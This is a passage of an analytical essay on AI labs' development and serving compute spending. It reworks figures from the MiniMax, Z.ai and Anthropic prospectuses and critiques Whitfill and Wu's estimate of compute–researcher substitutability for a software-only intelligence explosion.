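| Cloud services for training | 47.2 | 140.6 | 103.1 | 142.4 |
| Research staff | 18.7 | 40.4 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| Stock pay for research staff | 1.8 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Travel, outside services and other | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
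| Research and development, total | 70.0 | 189.0 | 138.7 | 180.3 |

Denain and Wu say they used the twelve months through September 2025, but their $141 million matches calendar 2024. Subtracting the first nine months of 2024 from the whole year leaves $37.5 million for the last quarter, and adding the first nine months of 2025 gives $180 million for the twelve months.

The error is probably in the article's text, not its calculation, because the 22.6 percent seems to be based on the correct total, $180 million. If final runs were 22.6 percent of $141 million, they cost $32 million, and Hailuo's $18 million would be 56 percent of that. If they were 22.6 percent of $180 million, they cost $41 million, and Hailuo's share would be 44 percent, much closer to the article's "about 40%".

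The difference matters most at the top of Hailuo's range. If Hailuo's final run cost $51 million and MiniMax's other final runs cost $22 million, final runs would account for 41 percent of $180 million but just over half of $141 million.

MiniMax's cloud bill covers nearly all of its compute. The company reported owning only $1.1 million of property and equipment at the end of September 2025, all of it office equipment and improvements to rented offices. At $2 per chip-hour, $180 million would rent about 10,000 chips around the clock for a year.

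### Z.ai's missing hardware

Z.ai's total is less complete. The $216 million covers only the fees Z.ai paid to outside suppliers of computing power for research and development. The company also owns and leases some computing equipment, for which Denain and Wu found no separate figure. They estimate the cost of final runs from FLOP, so a final run on Z.ai's own machines would still count in full, and the omission pushes the final runs' share of the total upwards.

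The effect is probably modest. Z.ai recorded about RMB 270 million of depreciation on property and equipment in 2024, or $38 million at Denain and Wu's exchange rate of 7.2. If all of it came from research machines, development compute would rise to about $254 million, and the share spent on final runs would fall from 12.3 to 10.5 percent.

The $216 million doesn't fit its stated period either. Epoch AI lists $183 million of development compute for Z.ai in the first half of 2025, which would leave only $33 million for the second half of 2024. Z.ai's research and development expenses in the second half of 2024 were about $186 million, so compute's share of those expenses would have risen from 18 percent to 83 percent from one half-year to the next. That is hard to believe, even if the $183 million includes some costs that the $216 million leaves out.

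The figure makes more sense as the total for calendar 2024. Z.ai spent RMB 3.18 billion on research and development in 2025, up 44.9 percent from 2024, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026). This implies about $305 million for 2024. Compute would then account for 71 percent of that year's R&D expenses, close to MiniMax's 74 percent in 2024.

If so, Z.ai's development compute for the period Denain and Wu meant to cover was probably around $315 million. Their 12.3 percent still holds if they calculated it from the larger total but printed the wrong one, as seems to have happened with MiniMax. If they calculated it from $216 million, final runs cost about $27 million and the correct share is about 8 percent.

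### Two utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning

The article gives two utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning. The range in the main text has a midpoint of 10 percent and the one in the appendix about 3 percent, so each FLOP would cost roughly three times as much under the appendix's range. The article doesn't make clear which range produced the published shares.

The effect of this inconsistency depends on how much reinforcement learning the models had. If it made up 5 percent of the FLOP in Z.ai's final runs, switching from the range in the main text to the one in the appendix would raise the estimated cost of those runs by about 23 percent, and a share of 12.3 percent would become about 15 percent. If the published figure already uses the appendix's range, switching to the main text's range would lower it to about 10 percent. The effect grows as labs shift compute towards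 reinforcement learning, so the same inconsistency would cause a larger error in a study of 2026 models.

MiniMax-M2 is the only model in the sample that a developer reported training in 8-bit arithmetic. Denain and Wu assume a peak speed of 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for it, about one and a half times their 16-bit figure, although 8-bit arithmetic usually doubles the speed of these chips. Assuming a doubling would lower the estimated cost of M2's final run by about a quarter.

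They also leave out models that a company trained for customers and never released publicly. They expect this to make little difference, since such models probably started from the same base models as the public ones and needed little extra training. The omission could matter somewhat more for Z.ai, which adapts models for individual clients, than for MiniMax.

None of these problems brings final runs close to half of Z.ai's development compute. At MiniMax, final runs would come close to half only if the Hailuo run was expensive and either chip prices were high or utilisation was low. The article's main claim, that final runs are a minority of development compute at all three companies, is therefore much more reliable than its exact percentages. Denain and Wu published the article in an Epoch newsletter for informal, more opinionated pieces, and it gives their own views, not those of Epoch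 as a whole.

### What the rest of the money bought

Epoch AI has also used the prospectuses to divide each company's total expenses, for shorter periods than those in the article:

| Millions of dollars | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Development compute | 142 | 183 |
| Serving compute | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 48 | 72 |
| Other | 86 | 48 |
| Total expenses | 314 | 312 |
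| Revenue | 53 | 27 |

Development took 79 percent of MiniMax's compute spending and 95 percent of Z.ai's. The gap comes more from how the two companies sell than from how they do research. About 85 percent of Z.ai's revenue in this period came from installing models on customers' own hardware. Those customers pay for the chips that run the models, so that compute doesn't appear in Z.ai's accounts. MiniMax runs its consumer products itself. An average of 27.6 million people used them each month, but only about 1.8 million paid during the nine months. MiniMax reports its serving costs under cost of sales, apparently for both free and paying users, which avoids one of the main difficulties with OpenAI's accounts.

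MiniMax separates training from serving less sharply than the table suggests, because it uses one system for both and moves chips between them as demand changes.

Epoch's expense totals for both companies look too high. MiniMax's cost of sales, marketing, administration, and research and development add up to $283 million, $31 million less than Epoch's total. Epoch seems to have added the company's income from investments and other sources, also $31 million, to its expenses. Removing it lowers "other" from $86 million to $55 million and raises development compute from 45 to 50 percent of all expenses. Z.ai's expense lines add up to about $289 million, compared with Epoch's $312 million. Epoch may have counted Z.ai's $22 million in stock pay for the half-year twice, which would explain almost the whole difference.

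These errors don't affect the compute figures, but Epoch's staff figures cover the whole company. MiniMax spent $48 million on all its staff but only $35 million on research staff, including stock pay, and the smaller figure is the relevant one for calculating labour's share of research spending.

The balance between development and serving has changed quickly since then. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) lists revenue of RMB 954 million, five times that of a year earlier. Research and development expenses rose by a third, to RMB 2.13 billion. Cost of revenue, which is revenue minus gross profit, rose more than sevenfold, from RMB 95 million to RMB 702 million, or from 6 percent of research and development expenses to 33 percent. Cost of revenue also includes staff and other items, so it doesn't measure serving compute, but Z.ai probably now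 spends well under 95 percent of its compute on development.

### Do followers need fewer experiments?

Denain and Wu use the three companies to test the idea that labs behind the frontier should need fewer experiments and therefore spend a larger share of their development compute on final runs. A lab at the frontier has many possible research directions and must run experiments to find out which work at scale. A lab further behind can learn much of this from papers and rumours, or by studying how the leading models behave. It can also train on text those models produce. Even knowing that something is possible helps, because the lab can stop exploring alternatives.

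MiniMax fits the prediction, with a ratio of experiments to final runs of about 3.4 to 1, compared with about 9 to 1 at OpenAI. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of distilling Claude models through more than 13 million exchanges, more than it attributed to DeepSeek or to Moonshot, another Chinese lab. Claude's outputs could have reduced MiniMax's experiment compute by replacing synthetic data that MiniMax would otherwise have generated itself. But Denain and Wu don't date the exchanges, so some or all of them may have come too late to affect the spending they studied.

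Z.ai doesn't fit, because it also trails the frontier but its ratio is about 7 to 1, much nearer to OpenAI's than to MiniMax's. The testing company Andon Labs found that a later Z.ai model, GLM-5, often identifies itself as Claude, which hints that Z.ai learned from Claude too. Denain and Wu consider this weak evidence, because a model can pick up such a habit from AI-written text on the web.

The contrast between the two followers also depends almost entirely on Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share is 12.2 percent, almost the same as Z.ai's 12.3 percent. The 12.2 percent is a lower bound, so it doesn't prove that the companies are alike, but it does mean that the best evidence for the catch-up idea is a rough guess about the cost of one video model.

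A small lab may also have a high share of final runs because it can't shrink them as easily as its budget. Suppose a competitive model costs $40 million to train, whoever trains it. That is 22 percent of MiniMax's $180 million but less than 1 percent of OpenAI's $5 billion. MiniMax would then have a high share of final runs because its budget is small, even if it learned nothing from other labs. OpenAI did train far more expensive models, but that was a choice MiniMax can't afford.

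The share is also a weak test in the other direction, because a follower that copies better methods may save compute on its final runs as well as on its experiments. If it halves both, the share stays the same. Z.ai's ratio is therefore compatible with a good deal of catching up.

Spending levels might be more informative. In 2024, Z.ai's spending on experiment compute was roughly a twentieth of OpenAI's $4.5 billion, yet in July 2025 a consultancy working for Z.ai ranked the company's GLM-4.5 model third in the world across twelve benchmarks. This is some evidence that a follower can get by with far fewer experiments in total. It is far from conclusive, because benchmark scores can overstate the ability of a model whose developers optimized for them, and because OpenAI's budget also paid for work on video, images and models that came out later.

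Applying a follower's ratio of experiment to final-run compute to a frontier lab could mislead anyone asking whether researchers or compute limit progress. With OpenAI's $500 million of final runs, MiniMax's ratio of 3.4 to 1 would give $1.7 billion of experiment compute, well under half of what Epoch's figures imply. Z.ai's ratio would give about $3.6 billion.

Denain and Wu say that three companies with wide error ranges are too few to settle the matter, and that they lack the reliable spending data to add more. MiniMax and Z.ai may supply more data, since both were also preparing to list on the Chinese mainland by June 2026, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026). New prospectuses could show whether the share MiniMax spends on final runs stays high in a year without a new Hailuo model.

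## Anthropic: the accounts in its 2026 prospectus

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. About a quarter went to serving paying customers, and at least two thirds went to training, research and its own staff's use of Claude. These figures are based on the prospectus Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026 (the date given in International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, 2026). The prospectus is much better evidence on a leading lab than the leaks about OpenAI. But Anthropic, unlike MiniMax, doesn't report its cloud bill for development separately, so outsiders have to work it out by subtraction.

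The original filing ran to 335 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), and left some figures blank, including third-quarter revenue. Anthropic added its third-quarter results on 2 November. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, lists an offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The company sold about 980 million at $83, and trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A US prospectus must contain audited annual accounts, but its half-year and quarterly figures are usually unaudited, so the total for 2025 is probably more reliable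 than those for 2026.

### What each line holds

Anthropic reports a single total for compute and infrastructure across all uses. It covers cloud fees, data-centre space, equipment leases and energy, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The accounts also divide this spending by purpose across three lines, which include other costs.

Anthropic's cost of revenue is mainly the cost of running its models for paying customers. Research and development covers training, research, internal use and research staff. Sales and marketing is mostly fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude, but it also seems to include the cost of free access.

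Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost at most $119 million in the first half of 2025 and $640 million in the first half of 2026. It doesn't explain how it got these ceilings, but its other figures suggest an answer. It reports that the whole sales and marketing line grew 16-fold. Partner fees and marketing, judging by the margins it gives, grew about 26-fold, from $0.12 billion to $3.17 billion. The two growth rates fit together if the line also contains other costs equal to the two ceilings:

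($3.17 billion + $0.64 billion) ÷ ($0.12 billion + $0.119 billion) ≈ 16

Tom's Hardware probably subtracted partner fees and marketing from the line and treated the remainder as the most that free access could have cost. The remainder presumably includes sales staff's pay, so compute for free users cost less than that. If so, the $3.17 billion the press gives for sales and marketing also leaves out about $640 million of the line.

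### The first halves of 2025 and 2026

| Billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 | Anthropic |
| Compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 | Anthropic |
| Cost of revenue | 1.02 | 2.38 | Anthropic |
| Free access, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 | Tom's Hardware |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 | Tom's Hardware |

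The last row is what remains of the compute bill after subtracting the two rows above it. For 2026:

$8.95 billion − $2.38 billion − $0.64 billion = $5.93 billion

This remainder is a minimum because the subtraction probably removes too much. If items other than compute made up a tenth of cost of revenue, and free users cost nothing, the remainder would be about $6.8 billion, or 76 percent of the compute bill instead of 66 percent.

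Paying customers accounted for at most 44 percent of compute in the first half of 2025 and at most 27 percent a year later. With free users included, the limits are 49 and 34 percent. The share of paying customers probably fell too, although the lower limit doesn't strictly prove it. For that share to have stayed the same, about 40 percent of cost of revenue must have gone to something other than compute in early 2025 and none of it in early 2026, which is hard to believe.

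According to Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026), a Swedish report, the Financial Times puts paying customers' share of compute at about 25 percent. The Swedish report assigns the rest to research and training, which overstates their share because the rest also includes free access and internal use.

The remainder grew almost fivefold in a year while total compute spending grew 3.8-fold, so growth in total compute would be a poor proxy for growth in research compute. Part of the remainder may also have paid for chips that weren't in use yet.

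### The third quarter of 2026

Anthropic's compute cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) gives a consistent compute cost of $18.808 billion for the first nine months, which leaves about $8.9 billion for the first half.

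Other reports make it possible to reconstruct the earlier quarters. Compute cost 251 percent of sales in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). The total for 2025 was $7.33 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Subtracting these figures from one another, and using the growth rates that Anthropic disclosed, gives the following:

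| Quarter | Revenue, billions of dollars | Compute, billions of dollars | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.4 |
| Second, 2025 | 0.79 | 1.39 | 0.6 |
| Third, 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05 | 0.7 |
| Fourth, 2025 | 2.05 | 2.95 | 0.7 |
| First, 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | 1.4 |
| Second, 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | 2.1 |
| Third, 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | 1.7 |

Anthropic told investors that it was earning more revenue per dollar of compute. The figure was higher than a year earlier but fell between the second and third quarters of 2026, as compute spending rose by 77 percent and revenue by 47 percent. The company also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It attributed the change mainly to $5 billion of capacity bought on short-term contracts, and also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations.

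The press reports on the amended filing don't give cost of revenue for the third quarter, so the split can't be calculated the same way for that period. If paying customers still took 27 percent of compute, serving them cost about $2.6 billion. If all the short-term capacity went to customers, serving them took more than half of the quarter's compute spending. The true figure is probably closer to the lower estimate, because at the first half's cost per dollar of sales, serving customers in the third quarter would have cost about $2.5 billion.

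Josh You finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that, over a longer period, Anthropic's compute spending has been growing faster than OpenAI's, which roughly triples each year. Anthropic spent only $433 million on compute in 2023. These growth rates cover all compute, so they don't show which company's experiment compute is growing faster.

### What the remainder hides

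The $5.93 billion for the first half of 2026 includes final training runs and internal use as well as experiments. Anthropic, which runs all its chips as one shared pool, doesn't disclose how much went to final training runs or internal use.

The shares that Denain and Wu found at other companies allow a rough estimate of what Anthropic's final runs cost. They would have cost about $0.6 billion in the half-year at OpenAI's 2024 share of just under 10 percent, or about $1.3 billion at MiniMax's 23 percent. That would leave between $4.6 billion and $5.4 billion for experiments and internal use. But neither share comes from a lab in Anthropic's position in 2026, and final runs may also be concentrated in certain half-years.

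Internal use of Claude was probably a small part of Anthropic's compute bill, at least in the spring. Its value at customer prices first exceeded the company's monthly personnel expenses in April 2026. Those expenses were probably no more than about $800 million a month, which was the average for all costs other than compute, partner fees and marketing in the first half of the year. Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar they paid. If Claude costs the same to run for staff, $800 million worth of internal use took about $120 million of compute a month, or about 6 percent of the second quarter's bill.

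That percentage has probably risen since. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, when the company had about 5,300 employees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi also interprets the core of the company's business plan as having AI systems build better AI systems. Staff may also run larger or unreleased models that cost more per task than the ones customers use.

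Even a small amount of internal use makes it hard to say how much of a research budget is labour, because the answer depends on how that use is counted. OnlyCFO's calculation of gross margins implies that Anthropic's research and development expenses for the half-year were about $9.7 billion. Subtracting at least $5.93 billion of compute leaves at most $3.8 billion for staff and everything else, so the labour share was no more than about 39 percent. If $400 million of the compute ran Claude as a substitute for researchers and programmers, counting that amount as labour at the cost of the chips would raise the maximum share to 43 percent. At customer prices, the same work would be worth about $2.7 billion, and the maximum share would be 54 percent.

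### Scarce chips and expensive chips

Anthropic told investors that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had available. Its serving share therefore reflects the compute it made available to customers rather than the amount they would have bought.

Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the chips it had in early 2026 reflected forecasts from late 2024 and early 2025. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has explained that it didn't order more because, if he bought $1 trillion of compute for the end of 2027 and revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"*, 2026). When demand surged, Anthropic had to divide a nearly fixed number of chips between customers and research.

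In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving paying customers, yet it kept at least two thirds of its compute for other work. If customers would have bought more at similar prices, Anthropic gave up a lot of revenue, which suggests that management placed a high value on compute for development. Compute was not necessarily the input that limited development, though. Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170 percent in the year to September, so the company seems to have been short of people as well.

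Scarcity can't explain the whole fall in the serving share, because each dollar of sales also required much less serving compute. Revenue grew 14-fold between the two half-years, while cost of revenue grew only 2.3-fold. Higher prices, better chips and more efficient models could all have contributed. In September, Anthropic said that its new Opus 5.5 model cost customers about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5, and that it had preserved its margins. If so, its own cost of serving a task must have fallen by about as much.

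Short-term contracts cost more, which complicates the analysis. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for more than 220,000 chips, under a contract confirmed in SpaceX's prospectus, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026). That is as much as $7.80 per chip-hour, though the chips are presumably faster than the ones DeepSeek priced at $2 an hour. Anthropic has since agreed to take more capacity, which will raise the bill to about $3.1 billion a month. Either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Google reportedly pays SpaceX even more per chip, about twice the market price for short rentals, according to podcast host Dwarkesh's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* (2026).

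These prices matter for the split because someone at Anthropic has to decide which use to charge for the expensive chips. Suppose that the $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter cost twice as much per chip-hour as the rest, and that 30 percent of all chip-hours served customers. The share of compute spending that appears as serving then depends on the accounting:

| Chips charged to customers | Serving cost, billions of dollars | Share of compute spending |
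|---|---|---|
| Long-term capacity only | 2.2 | 22% |
| Average price of all capacity | 3.0 | 30% |
| Short-term capacity only | 4.4 | 45% |

There is a reasonable case for each method. Anthropic could argue that it rented the extra chips only because customers needed them, so the whole cost should be assigned to serving customers. It could also argue that research would have needed the extra chips if it weren't already using the cheaper ones. Since outsiders don't know which method the company uses, a change in its serving share could come from a change in prices, even if the chips were used in the same way as before.

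Anthropic expects to use more short-term capacity soon. It has $69.8 billion of purchase and lease commitments due in the 12 months after September, nearly all for compute, while its third-quarter spending was equivalent to about $39 billion a year. It also plans to buy more chips and install them in rented data centres. Once it amortises those chips, its accounts will depend on how long it assumes a chip remains useful.

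The SpaceX contract could lead to double counting because SpaceX owns xAI, the competing lab that develops the Grok models. Counting all of SpaceX's AI chips as xAI's compute and then adding Anthropic's spending would include the rented chips twice. It would also overstate xAI's capacity for experiments.

### How close were the press estimates?

Before the filing, estimates based on press reports put Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference. The $6.8 billion total is only 7 percent below the $7.33 billion in the filing.

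The estimated split between development and serving is harder to check. The estimates put development at 60 percent of compute. If the missing $530 million was all development, the correct share is 63 percent, and if it was all serving, 56 percent. Either error would be small by the standards of this subject. But one estimate could also be too high and the other too low, and those errors would mostly cancel in the total. The "training" figure may also not have covered exactly the same work as the remainder in the filing.

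The inference figure is at least consistent with the half-year accounts. Subtracting the first half of 2025's cost of revenue, $1.02 billion, from $2.7 billion leaves $1.68 billion for the second half, or 34 percent of that half-year's compute. This falls between the shares for the first half of 2025 (44 percent) and the first half of 2026 (27 percent). The second half's gross margin would be about 51 percent, also between the margins for those two periods. This doesn't prove the estimate was right, but an error of a billion dollars would make the trend look odd.

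In July 2026, Dwarkesh guessed that Anthropic earned a margin of more than 80 percent on its newest model. The company's overall gross margin for the first half was 85 percent. He also thought that labs were spending a growing share of their compute on inference, with OpenAI's share probably near half or above it, but Anthropic's share had been falling. He had expected labs to resist increasing inference's share, because spending most of their compute on customers would signal that better models were no longer worth the investment.

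Revenue figures in the press also tend to be more accurate than cost figures. In October, Bloomberg reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, according to thezvi. The amended filing listed $16.96 billion and 15 percent. Bloomberg's revenue figure was off by only about 1 percent, but the four-point difference in margin, on $17 billion of revenue, amounts to almost $700 million of costs.

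Mixing different measures of revenue can cause larger errors. Amodei said in February that Anthropic's revenue "went to" $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025, but the filing gives $4.59 billion. He was presumably describing the annual rate at the end of the year, which is much higher than the year's total when a company grows this fast. At the 40 percent gross margin that Dwarkesh gives for 2025, revenue of $4.59 billion implies serving costs of about $2.75 billion, close to the press estimate. The same margin applied to Amodei's figure would imply about $5.7 billion, leaving less than a quarter of the year's compute for development.

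## Whitfill and Wu: estimating substitution without data on experiments

Anthropic's prospectus covers only a few years at one lab, and outsiders still have to infer from it how much compute went to experiments. To estimate sigma, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, economists need figures for experiment compute at several labs over many years, which they can compare with changes in prices. No lab has published such a series. In 2025 Whitfill and Wu, of MIT and Yale, estimated sigma using data on four labs from 2014 to 2024 and a stand-in for experiment compute. One version of their model gave a sigma of 2.58, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes, while the other gave −0.10, which would make them close to perfect complements.

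### Why sigma matters for runaway progress

Whitfill and Wu wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a "software-only" intelligence explosion, in which algorithms improve faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. In their model, algorithms of quality A improve as follows:

yearly increase in A = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

K is research compute, and L is human and artificial research labour. F combines the two with an elasticity of substitution σ and gives compute a weight of γ. The exponent φ (phi) determines whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder, and λ (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for researchers getting in each other's way. θ only sets the scale.

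Better algorithms let a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, so L grows with A. Whether growth then runs away depends on sigma:

| Sigma | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

With the invented values φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, the left-hand sides are 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, so an explosion happens only if sigma is above 1. If sigma is below 1, fixed compute caps F, so an explosion would require φ above 1. In that case, a constant human staff could have set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

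A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Whitfill and Wu first posted the study, pointed out that better algorithms may also reduce the compute that experiments need. Research compute and labour would then both grow with A, and the condition would be φ + λ > 1 whatever sigma is. Whitfill accepted the argument and said it had changed his view. Sigma still matters if algorithms reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers faster than they reduce the compute needed for experiments, which is possible because running a model and training one are different tasks.

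### The data

A lab that keeps its research costs as low as possible will choose its mix of compute and staff so that

ln(research compute ÷ headcount) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ compute price)

Sigma is therefore the slope of a line through the data. If wages double relative to the price of compute, research compute per employee quadruples when sigma is 2 and rises by 41 percent when sigma is 0.5. Each lab has its own constant, so the estimate uses only changes within a lab over time. Permanent differences between labs, such as OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, don't affect it.

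| Variable | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | PitchBook | Includes staff who do no research |
| Wage | DeepMind's accounts for 2014–2023 and OpenAI's for 2016–2018; otherwise job postings, salary websites and news reports | Much guesswork outside the accounts |
| Compute price | Cloud rental prices collected by Epoch AI, per FLOP | The mix of chips at each lab is partly a guess |
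| Training compute | Epoch AI's database of notable models, added up by year | A year without a major release gets the previous year's figure |
| Research compute | One third of training compute | No data of its own |

Each observation is a firm-year, or one lab in one year. Whitfill and Wu list periods starting in 2016 for OpenAI, 2014 for DeepMind, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek, all ending in 2024. These add up to 25 firm-years, but their tables have 27. One of the extra two falls before 2020 and one after, so they may be OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, the years those labs started.

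Counting all staff doesn't distort the estimate if researchers have stayed a constant share of them, and assuming that salary is 40 percent of total pay doesn't distort it if that share has also stayed constant. The research compute figures have a more serious problem, because the one-third ratio behind them comes from a single press report that OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $3 billion on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every lab in every year back to 2014, and they call the result the coarsest of their variables.

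They also applied it to a narrower quantity than the one OpenAI had measured, since the training compute in Epoch's database is for the models themselves and OpenAI's "training" line covered much more. Epoch AI's figures imply a 9 to 1 ratio of experiments to final runs, which is 27 times the ratio in the study.

### Two versions and their results

The first version measures research compute in FLOP. The second replaces it with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run:

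E = x × research compute ÷ training compute

The factor x allows for learning from small experiments. If a run one-thousandth the size of the largest is just as informative, x is 1,000. This version adds ln(training compute) to the regression as a control, with a predicted coefficient of 1 − σ.

The table gives the estimates of sigma, with standard errors in brackets:

| Sample or method | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
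|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 on | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Local wages as instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

Sigma cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is well within the margin of error of zero. If sigma were zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the number of experiments grew with them.

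The two versions give different results because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. If compute gets ten times cheaper while the largest run gets a thousand times bigger, a full-size experiment costs a hundred times more. By these figures, labs spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, as they would if cheaper compute could replace researchers. But if they were spending a growing share on experiments whose price was rising, they presumably couldn't replace those experiments with more researchers.

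The standard errors look small for such rough data. Whitfill and Wu cluster them by firm, which tends to understate uncertainty when there are only four firms. They also report larger standard errors, 0.66 and 0.42, from a simulation that adds random noise to each variable according to how much they trust it. Even with these, each main estimate is more than two standard errors from 1. But the simulation adds noise to each variable independently, so the larger standard errors don't account for errors in the research compute data that are correlated with prices.

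The raw-compute results vary more than the paper suggests when it describes them as qualitatively similar in every check. With data from 2020 on, sigma is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is compatible with both strong substitutes and complements. The 16 firm-years in that sample are also the ones most like today's labs. With adjusted compute prices, sigma is 0.89, which is below 1 while the main estimate is above it, though only by about one standard error.

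The adjustment seems to come from the forum discussion. If better algorithms make experiments cheaper, the rental price of a chip understates how fast the cost of research compute has fallen. Whitfill therefore assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, adjusted the price ratio accordingly, and got 0.89 with a standard error of 0.10, the same figures as in the paper.

This correction looks incomplete. When experiments run on effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by efficiency A, the cheapest mix satisfies

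ln(A × research compute ÷ headcount) = constant + σ × ln(A × wage ÷ compute price)

The efficiency term A belongs on both sides of the equation. Whitfill describes adding it only to the prices, and if he left the left-hand side unchanged, the estimate of 0.89 is too low. If prices, efficiency and compute per employee all grew at steady rates, the estimates of 2.58 without A and 0.89 with it imply that wages rose by roughly 73 percent a year relative to the price of compute. Putting A on both sides then gives a sigma of about 1.55. Under the same assumption, the full correction pulls 2.58 towards 1 but can never take it below 1. So 0.89 is weak evidence that compute and researchers are complements, although the check does show how much the result depends on the treatment of algorithmic progress.

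### What remains when research compute is a fixed fraction

The one-third assumption has a consequence that the paper only touches on, in a footnote. The algebra here goes a step further than the footnote does. If research compute is always c times training compute, then

ln(research compute ÷ headcount) = ln c + ln(training compute) − ln(headcount)

The second version of the model uses ln(training compute) as a control, so training compute appears on both sides of the regression. The control absorbs it and the constant absorbs ln c, leaving only −ln(headcount) for the price ratio to explain. The estimated sigma is therefore the negative of headcount's response to relative prices, with training compute held fixed, and contains no information on experiments. An estimate of −0.10 means that headcount was about 0.1 percent higher for each 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute.

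Whitfill and Wu would have gotten the same estimate with c set at 9 or 1,000, or even with a different c for each lab, since each lab has its own constant. In a footnote, they concede that they "are essentially assuming" a constant number of frontier experiments. With c at one third and x at 1, for example, every lab could run a third of a full-size experiment per final run in both 2014 and 2024. They also warn there that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

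The first version has no control for training compute, so its estimate of 2.58 reflects changes in training compute rather than in the compute used for experiments. The estimate is the response of training compute to relative prices minus the response of headcount. It shows that labs trained much bigger models per employee as compute got cheaper, but not whether they also ran more experiments per employee.

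The second version explains 98 percent of the variation in research compute per employee, and 99.5 percent for DeepMind alone. For the same reason, this fit is less impressive than it looks. Much of it comes from having training compute on both sides of the equation.

The two main estimates also fit badly with the theory behind the second one. If sigma is −0.10, the coefficient on training compute should be 1.10. Whitfill and Wu don't report that coefficient, but the prediction can be tested because, by the rules of regression, the gap between the two estimates, 2.69, must equal the coefficient multiplied by the response of training compute to relative prices. That response would then be about 2.44. Since 2.58 is this response minus the response of headcount, the response of headcount would have to be about −0.15. The labs would have had to employ fewer people as wages rose relative to the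 price of compute, when in fact they grew enormously. A true sigma slightly above zero would remove the contradiction and is well within the margin of error, so this doesn't refute the second version, but it does mean that the exact figure deserves little weight.

### The $30 million objection

A commenter on the forum version objected that the figures were too low. By the study's method, OpenAI used about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training in 2023 and 2024, and a third of that, 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for research. That research compute would have cost around $30 million, but OpenAI reportedly spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone.

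The $30 million is about right as a conversion, since 25 percent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour give a cost of $29 million. But Epoch's figures imply $4.5 billion of experiment compute for 2024, about 150 times as much. The wrong ratio between experiments and final runs accounts for a factor of 27. The remaining factor of between five and six comes from final runs that the count misses, the largest of which is GPT-4.5, released in 2025.

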